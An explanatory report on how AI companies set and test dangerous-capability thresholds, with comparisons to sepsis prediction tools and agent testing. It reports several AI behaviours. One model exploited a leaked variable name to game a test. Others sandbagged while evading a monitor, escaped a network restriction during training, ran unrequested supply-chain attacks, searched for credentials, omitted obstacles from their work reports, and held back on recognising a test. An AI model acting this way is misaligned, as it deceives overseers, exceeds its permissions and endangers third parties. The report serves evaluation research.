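Although the thresholds are given in decimals, they are also imprecise. With only 12 scientists, the 80th percentile is close to the third-best score, so one unusually good or bad participant could move it. A percentile only compares the model with experts, and a model could answer questions better than four in five virologists without being much help to a novice in the laboratory. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, access to leading models did not significantly change how many novices finished the core tasks.

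OpenAI says that thresholds for the Critical level were difficult to set and that it expects to change them. Astra was well below three of the four, so somewhat different thresholds would not have changed those results. It came closest on viral shells, where it would have exceeded a threshold of 0.50.

OpenAI introduced three of the four Critical tests in the same system card that reports Astra's scores on them. A company could replace tests in this way to drop one that its model had done badly on. OpenAI says it was already working on the new tests before it began testing Astra, and it published Astra's results on the two tests it was retiring. Astra scored 0% on one, against a threshold of 30%, and 11% on the other, against 90%, so replacing them did not change the verdict. In one of the retired tests, some versions of the model also worked out how many of the five options were correct,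 because a variable name in the test environment included "single_true".

### When a test can no longer clear a model

Many of these tests are rule-out tests, which are better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. A model that can't find the mistake in a laboratory protocol is unlikely to guide a novice through making a virus, so a low score is reassuring. But a model that finds every mistake might still be a poor guide, so a high score shows only that this test can't rule the danger out.

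As models improve, a rule-out test becomes less informative. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would exceed the threshold 98% of the time. If 10% of harmless models also exceed it, a high score raises the probability of danger to 71%, and a low score reduces it to about 0.6%. If, a few years later, perhaps 90% of harmless models exceed the same threshold, a high score raises the probability only from 20% to 21%.

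OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four High biology tests because they are saturated, and it has already retired two cybersecurity tests. It now uses ExploitBench, among other tests, which requires a model to turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort, but OpenAI suspects that memory inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it used a different one it recalled from training. OpenAI therefore built another version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff.

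In February 2026, Anthropic wanted to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. In one test, the model had to make a program run faster. A 300-fold speedup represented about 40 hours of expert work, and Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental setup. With the test saturated, Anthropic relied largely on an internal survey of 16 people. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the release but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down. People who work with a model every day may know more about it than a saturated test can show, but outsiders can't repeat their judgement, and they work for the company that wants to sell the model.

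When no test can clear a model, the company can treat it as dangerous. This is a small burden if the safeguards already exist, as they did for Astra in biology. The burden is much larger at a level the company has never reached before, which gives it a reason to decide that the model is below that level. gentic.news argues that this bias is worst when a threshold describes an end point, such as the ability to develop an entirely new weapon. Since no test goes that far, evaluators never see a model cross the threshold, and the company concludes that it hasn't. Intermediate warning levels would help, because a company would have to act on evidence that it can collect.

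Low scores may also become less trustworthy, because a rule-out test is useful only if the model tries to do well. Deliberately doing badly is called sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of them for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it sandbags without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably.

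### Three companies' frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic revised or began revising their frameworks in 2026. The table compares these frameworks with Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Preparedness Framework (April 2025), under revision | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) |
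| Dangerous levels | In words, such as CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons | In words, High and Critical | In words, called critical capability levels |
| Numbers | On some tests | On some tests, as indicative thresholds | On some tests, as alert thresholds |
| What crossing a level triggers | Safeguards, and an account of the remaining risk in a published Risk Report | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | A response plan, and a safety case before release |
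| Who sets and changes the levels | Anthropic | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group | Google DeepMind, through internal governance bodies |

All three companies set their own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic has given outsiders some influence over how it applies its policy. According to Anthropic's published change log, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, has been able to request an external review of Risk Reports since April 2026 and has had to approve the reviewers since then.

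OpenAI and Anthropic both make exceptions for competition. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said it might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. These exceptions are understandable, since a company that holds back alone may prevent little harm, but together they can lower the standard for everyone by allowing other companies to follow the first one that releases a dangerous model.

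In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In May, it had published a separate document on how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). California can fine a large AI company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which gives a company that expects to miss a commitment a reason to remove it first.

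### Anthropic's pledge to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic pledged in 2023, in the first version of its policy, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. This was the company's best-known commitment, and it dropped it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

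Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. It also publishes Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals on which it grades itself. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that Anthropic made these changes partly because the capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than expected. A saturated test, for example, may not show whether a model has crossed a threshold. A promise to stop at that threshold could then halt a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

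That is a good reason to define the thresholds better or add warning levels, but it doesn't explain the exception for competitors. The argument for the exception is that a company that pauses alone gives the lead to others, who may be less careful. This may well be true, but a pledge that applies only to a company with a significant lead wouldn't require anyone to stop if, for example, three companies were within a month of one another, and companies have the least time to be careful in a race that close.

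Critics also objected to how Anthropic had used the pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the pledge can't undo that choice. He says flexibility is the new policy's basic design principle, and he expects the policy to have some influence on what Anthropic does. The new policy may be more honest if Anthropic would have broken the old pledge anyway, but outsiders can no longer use the company's policy to predict when it would stop.

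### Three decisions in 2026

Anthropic has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, although without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. According to gentic.news, Anthropic still applied protections against both known and novel weapons to Mythos 5. This reduces the harm if the judgment is wrong, but it also means the threshold did not determine which safeguards the model received.

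Both levels already existed, but the wording of CB-2 had changed that year. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that an earlier version concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new version, a model has to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but read literally, the new threshold is harder to reach, because a model could greatly help a team of experts without being able to replace the best specialist in the world. Anthropic may have meant this all along. To rule out the possibility that it raised the threshold because of its next models' scores, it would have to show that the people who reworded it didn't yet know those scores.

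Anthropic can also clear a model by comparing it with one it has already assessed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 concludes that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5. The comparison saves effort, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5. An overall comparison could also miss that a generally weaker model is stronger in biology.

Under OpenAI's written conditions, a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. It paused any internal work on Astra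 that did not yet meet stricter security rules, without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. Much of the evidence came from tests in which experts supervised the model without giving it ideas. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

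OpenAI still had to decide whether this amounted to "many" systems. The results of an outside test were less alarming. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* notes that neither model solved a challenge in the hardest category. A company that wanted to stay below Critical could have used these results to argue its case, but OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

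OpenAI released Astra two days later. At first it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and it planned to extend this to more defenders through an access programme. It also added a monitoring system that can stop the model if its reasoning or actions suggest it is doing something unauthorised. The framework required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leadership judged that these safeguards met that standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already objected that nobody could tell what level of assurance would be enough for High models.

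OpenAI's Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker with ten tries would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance may be far lower, because the set is deliberately difficult and OpenAI has further layers of protection. But the company set no maximum in advance for how often an attacker may succeed, so it is hard to judge whether the refusal rate is high enough.

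OpenAI made the third decision on different grounds. In September it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. The model had failed to meet a performance floor for following limits, rather than shown a new dangerous capability. OpenAI had already introduced alignment tests that could block a model from internal use. No numerical pass threshold for GPT-6.1 Astra has come to light, so OpenAI appears to have used judgement to decide whether the model was reliable enough.

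In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model's alignment results were mostly similar to those of GPT-6 Astra, but it more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting on its work. Without a published minimum, outsiders can't check whether GPT-6.2 Astra met a standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed. OpenAI also rated the new model High for AI self-improvement, the first time it has given that rating to a model it released, and responded with more monitoring and alignment checks. thezvi doubts that these would be enough if the danger were real.

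The biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra show that a low score can be hard to interpret. The model did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's High-level tests, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and held back, and the model did show more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. But this is a guess, and the two sets of tests may measure different skills.

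OpenAI has also begun to move some of its checks from release to training. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning. It admits that it can't yet make these as rigorous as the safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. An incident had just shown why training needs checks. On 20 September, a model in training got around a network restriction and gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The company had also paused some training for two weeks that summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused both times in response to an incident, not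 because a model had crossed a numerical threshold.

### Testing a model without its safeguards

Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, so the model they test differs from the one customers get. AISI did this with a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra and published the results on 28 September. In simulations, Astra carried out supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on). Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its assigned task. The Next Web reported that this happened in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol ("GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests").

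OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which detect and block harmful activity, were off during the test, so the 29.2% doesn't estimate how often the released model would complete an attack. To estimate that for the same situations, evaluators would also need to know what share of attacks the safeguards miss. If they missed one in ten, Astra would complete an attack in about 2.9% of runs, and if they missed one in a thousand, in about 0.03%. AISI's test can't measure that share, but it does show how much depends on the safeguards, which OpenAI needs to know when deciding how strong to make them.

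OpenAI's own test, run without production safeguards, ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI gave them very difficult or impossible hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding computer systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests that simulated the original benchmark, while Astra never did. OpenAI had based the test on the Hugging Face attack, and training after that incident may have taught Astra to avoid that kind of shortcut without teaching it to respect limits everywhere. On 9 September, before AISI published its results, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

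Astra also did better in a third test, a simulation of 54,218 internal tasks. OpenAI's monitors flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. But Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol. A company with a single threshold for "misaligned behaviour" could pass or fail Astra depending on which of these tests it chose.

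Removing safeguards can also make the test dangerous. In July, AISI gave several models a hacking challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that the agents in those runs used Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in configurations that customers can't buy.

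### Scoring twelve frameworks

The companies' frameworks are weak by the standards of older industries. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The study came out before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, so the 34% applies to a policy the company has since replaced.

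All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them. This helps to explain why the important thresholds have no numbers, since a company can't calculate a threshold from a level of risk it hasn't defined. An airport that will tolerate one collision in 1,000 years can use that figure to calculate a limit on missed drones.

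AI is a young field, and it may seem unfair to judge its companies by the standards of aviation, which engineers developed over decades and after many accidents. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for this reason. They also scored companies' written commitments rather than their practices, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. The choice of criteria is open to dispute as well. Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, helped write the standard it is based on, and another group might have weighted the criteria differently.

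One comparison in the study avoids part of this problem. A company that matched the best score any of the twelve achieved on each criterion would get 51%, almost three times the median, using only practices that at least one of them had already written down. The figure is probably somewhat generous, because scoring involves judgement and taking the highest of twelve scores tends to pick out the lenient ones. It also doesn't prove that one company could adopt all these practices at once.

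For analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting thresholds, a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score only 28%, and the median company scored 17%. The companies can fairly say that the science is young, since even the best of them have not worked out how to do this work. For governance, the combined best practices would score 75%, but the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score was also zero for having an executive in charge of risk, which requires no new science.

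## Do test results predict how a system behaves in use?

Test results sometimes predict a system's behaviour in use closely, but even a very large test can be badly wrong. An airport that tests a drone detector on 299 flights in May to predict its performance in January has to assume that the detector will still be the same, that January's drones and weather will resemble those in the test, that the guards will work in much the same way, and that the test counted the missed drones that matter. Flying more drones in May would not make any of these assumptions safer. The best evidence about them comes from measuring systems again after people have begun to rely on them.

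### A sepsis warning that did worse in hospital

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can kill quickly, so hospitals want to detect it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff. Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

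*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. In 183 cases, the model flagged a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, and staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each of these.

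The samples are too large for the gap to be due to chance. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes it to how each test defined success. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so when a doctor suspected sepsis and prescribed them, the patient's score could rise and the model could seem to have predicted what the doctor already knew. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the investigators, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides had defined sepsis differently. But hospitals buy warning systems to find cases their doctors haven't noticed, which Epic's figure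 did not measure.

Conditions can also change while the software stays the same. The university switched off the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the model may have performed worse because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients. It adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of staff or beds.

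### A better forecast for version 2

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Its own tests at three sites gave an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had just switched to the new version. In use, its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, so Epic's tests had predicted it well. The old version ran silently alongside it and did worse at every site, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. All four sites used the same definition of sepsis, so the wide range for the old version suggests that its accuracy depended heavily on the hospital.

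In version 2, Epic had addressed some of the earlier problems, and each hospital had adjusted the model using data from its own past patients before switching it on. The study does not show how well version 2 would have done without that adjustment.

The AUC was also only one of the things a hospital needed to know:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
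| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis rate among visits studied | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but four in five of its flagged patients did not have sepsis, largely because sepsis was rare there. With Oregon's sepsis rate and the same error rates, about half of MetroHealth's flagged patients would have had sepsis.

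Version 2 can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis before they had one. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's cases. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there instead of 60%.

Measured accuracy also changes if investigators count every score separately instead of counting each visit once. Michigan's AUC falls from 0.82 to 0.72. Staff at the four sites would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

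Data from real use can also mislead. The study identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, which an alert may prompt a doctor to place. A patient could therefore be counted as having sepsis because of the alert, making the alert appear correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which suggests this effect was small. They did not study whether the new model saved lives. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

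### Forecasting how a chatbot will misbehave

A chatbot's users can ask it anything, so its developers can't list every request it will get. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used real conversations as test cases for four releases of the GPT-5 series. They took conversations between users and an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After each release, the same grader counted them in the new model's real conversations.

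When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times as common or as rare after a release, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's older tests consist of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and they cover only prohibited content. On the categories that both covered, the new method was right 92% of the time and the older tests 54%, hardly better than chance. A model's score on such hard prompts, like a red team's findings, does not necessarily rise and fall with its failure rate in ordinary use.

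The forecast rates also correlated strongly with the real ones (*r* = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but repeating the previous model's rates would probably give a high correlation too, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. When Williams and colleagues compared the two approaches for GPT-5.4, their method did better for 11 of the 20 categories but no better overall. It was more useful in the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with a smaller error in 8 of them.

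The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

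OpenAI tested its own method on its own models, and it made the forecasts for three of the four releases in retrospect. It finalized the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, but it had improved the method after that model's release. Outsiders can try something similar with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data.

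### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

AI agents' behavior is harder to predict because they take many steps and affect the world as they go. Richard and colleagues examined 240 testing practices described in 26 documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, to find out what testers assume about the systems they test. They identified eight assumptions in four groups and argue that all eight hold less well for agents.

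| Group | What testers assume | How an agent can weaken the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Behaviour falls into classes that a sample can represent | It combines permitted actions in ways nobody listed |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs | It chooses which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and systems stay the same | It gains tools or other agents after the test |
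| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from one stable process | Early differences carry over into later steps |
| Stability | Evidence remains valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes while its software does not |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Its parts pass each other messages that no tester wrote |
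| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and stop it in time | It acts too fast, or in too many places, to follow |

Tools give an agent more ways to act than testers can try. Suppose an agent that allocates troops can reassign any unit. Moving a maintenance unit may be harmless, but moving the unit that protects the main attack could be disastrous if the attack is an hour away. A tester who treats both as "reassignments" and tests only one may learn nothing about the other. Agents also use tools to fetch their own information. If an agent consults different sources in fog than in clear weather, the tester can't easily tell whether the fog or the sources caused a difference in the results.

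Small error rates add up over the steps of a long task and over a series of updates. An agent that gets 99% of steps right can still fail a large share of 50-step tasks.

When an agent delegates work, the whole system may fail even if each part does its job. For example, three agents could write plans for supplies, strikes and reconnaissance that are each sound but assume different timetables. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe output 43% of the time, although attacking either model alone had worked less than 3% of the time.

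### A different agent a week later

Suppose the airport adds an agent that reads the drone detector's alerts, decides which ones to show the guards, and keeps notes to improve its choices. On Monday it passes its test by showing the guards the alert for every real drone. On Wednesday the guards dismiss six alerts from the eastern fence that were caused by gulls, and the agent notes that alerts from that fence are usually gulls. The following Monday, a drone crosses the eastern fence, and the agent withholds the alert because of its note.

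Nobody has updated the software, so a rule requiring re-testing after updates would not apply. But the agent is no longer the same one that passed the test, because its notes now affect what it does. The airport could erase the notes every night, but then the agent would stop learning which alerts are useful.

Richard and colleagues describe a similar problem on warships. An agent maintains the picture of nearby vessels from one watch to the next, and passes on its own inferences together with what the sensors observed. The incoming officer can't tell the inferences from the observations, and because the software hasn't changed, nothing prompts anyone to test the agent again.

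One method they describe is to keep a frozen copy of the agent and its memory as they were when it passed, and give the copy a sample of the live inputs the working agent receives. If the airport's frozen copy shows the guards an alert that the working agent suppresses, the notes are a likely cause. The airport would have to repeat each comparison several times, because agents can give different answers to the same input even when their memory hasn't changed.

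### Narrower claims

The airport may be unable to show that its agent "handles alerts safely", but Richard and colleagues argue that evaluators can still support narrower claims, provided the methods mature:

- The agent does a particular job under stated conditions, such as sorting alerts from one detector at one airport.
- Evaluators can recognise a bad sequence of steps even if the final answer looks right.
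- Software checks certain actions against written rules and blocks forbidden ones before they take effect.
- Results vary between repeated runs by no more than a measured amount.

Some of these methods also have weaknesses. Evaluators often use another AI model to judge an agent's steps, because people can't read thousands of long records. In one experiment that the review cites, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judge's false positive rate by up to 90%.

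The review draws its conclusions by comparing descriptions of test methods with the properties of agents, and does not measure how much worse tests predict the behaviour of agents. It covers only public documents. It largely does not assess supervisability, because that would require studies of how people work with the systems.

At OpenAI, Williams and colleagues replayed coding sessions from the company's staff, using a model to imitate the tools' responses. They then asked another model to pick the real session from a pair. When the imitating model had little information, the judge mistook its session for the real one 11.6% of the time. When it had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The second result is encouraging for short continuations of coding work, but the judge could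 have overlooked differences that affect how an agent behaves.

### Broken tasks, leaked answers and too little time

A faulty test can predict badly even if the system and its users never change. In the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, models change the code of real software projects and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended it in February 2026 because test material from an older benchmark had leaked. OpenAI withdrew that advice in July, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

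An automated filter picked out 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and experienced software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI did not examine the remaining 445 tasks as closely, so they may contain further faults. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit, which found that 15 to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is a narrower category than "broken", which also includes tasks that are too easy.

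Good solutions can fail because some of the hidden tests require details that the instructions never mention, and because some instructions are misleading about the required behaviour. Other tests check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. When the results are used to enforce a ceiling on hazardous capability, unfair failures are the more dangerous fault, because they make a model look less capable than it is.

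The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken and don't measure skill, a model that scored 23.3% could have solved between 0 and 33% of the sound tasks, and one that scored 80.3% could have solved between 72 and 100%. The broken tasks therefore can't explain the whole rise. But a company that required 80% on the sound tasks couldn't tell from a score of 80.3% whether its model had passed.

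A score of 80.3% also means the model passed at least a third of the broken tasks, since only 70% of the tasks are sound. The tests for the broken tasks may have been too lenient, or the model may have guessed well or seen the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

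Leaked answers inflate a model's score without improving how well it performs for customers. If a model has memorized the answers to 20% of the tasks and can solve half of the rest, it scores 60%, but it will solve only half of customers' new tasks. Test sets that developers never see reduce this risk.

Evaluators may also miss what a model can do because they run out of time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that tests models' abilities in biology, five business days with Astra before its release. SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its work, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra's attack on a browser took more than a day, so a one-day trial would have recorded the attack as a failure.

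### Models that recognise a test

Some models can detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. To measure how recognisable OpenAI's tests are, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified 98.9 to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations.

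A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. In 1.2 to 26.8% of cases in alignment tests, depending on the kind of test, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations. The monitoring model also judged that such thoughts affected GPT-5.2's decisions more often in those tests than in simulated conversations.

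These shares give a rough idea of how far a test result could be wrong. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of test runs, but never in runs where it mentions being tested. Suppose also that it would have misbehaved in every one of those runs if it hadn't recognised the test. Its true rate would then be about 4% if it mentions being tested in 1.2% of runs, and about 30% if it does so in 26.8%. The second assumption is extreme, but the estimate could still be too low, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

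Using real conversations reduces the problem. In OpenAI's simulated deployments, recognition rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. But developers can't take every test case from past conversations, because they also need to know how a model would behave in rare and dangerous situations. Tests of those situations are often artificial.

Evaluators disagree about how serious this is. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models when they believe no one is watching, NPR reported. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue long-term goals. Both may be right, since Mallen was describing current models and Selsam was describing a trend.

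### Is an imperfect forecast better than none?

Mallen also said it is very difficult to make sure that results reveal much outside the test settings. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, still counts test results among the best evidence about the safety of AI models. Without tests, a company deciding whether to release a model would have to base its expectations on guesswork and on how earlier models behaved.

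Some tests predict little better than guesswork. Suppose a company prepares 100 updates, of which 50 make some failure much more common and 50 make it much rarer. A test that predicts the direction correctly for 92% of each group would flag 46 bad updates and 4 good ones. A test that is right 54% of the time would flag 27 bad updates and 23 good ones, so the company would lose little by dropping it.

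A misleading result can do more harm than no result, because it gives people a reason to stop testing. Hospitals commonly install sepsis prediction tools without first checking them on their own patients, according to Wong and colleagues. If Epic had published no performance figure for its first model, some hospitals might have tried it on old patient records before switching on the alerts.

### Checking the forecast after release

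Developers can check whether a test predicts how a system behaves in use by writing down a forecast before release and measuring the same thing afterwards. Williams and colleagues fix the grader's instructions in advance, so nobody can change the definition of a failure after seeing the real figures. After release, they look for kinds of failure nobody had been tracking, check whether known failures became more or less common as predicted, and compare the forecast rates with the measured ones.

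Large forecasting errors can show up quickly. At the forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000, a sample of 20,000 replies would most likely have contained no cases of GPT-5.4's calculator hacking, but at the real rate of 35.2 per 100,000 it would contain about seven. A developer who checks only once may still get an unrepresentative figure, because rates change while a model is in use. OpenAI found that, for the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next.

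Failures are harder to count if nobody sees them. The airport knows about every alert from its drone detector, but not about the drones it misses. It could hire spotters to watch the sky without seeing the alerts. If they spot 200 drones and the detector missed 6 of them, its measured miss rate is 3%. A detector with the forecast miss rate of 1% would miss 6 or more less than 2% of the time, so the forecast was probably too optimistic. The true rate may be higher still, because drones that people can see are probably also easier for the detector to find.

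Monitoring comes too late for a failure that does irreversible harm the first time it happens. It is also unlikely to reveal very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. People who use a model to plan a crime have a reason to hide it, so a lack of reported misuse is weak evidence that the model was below its hazard ceiling.

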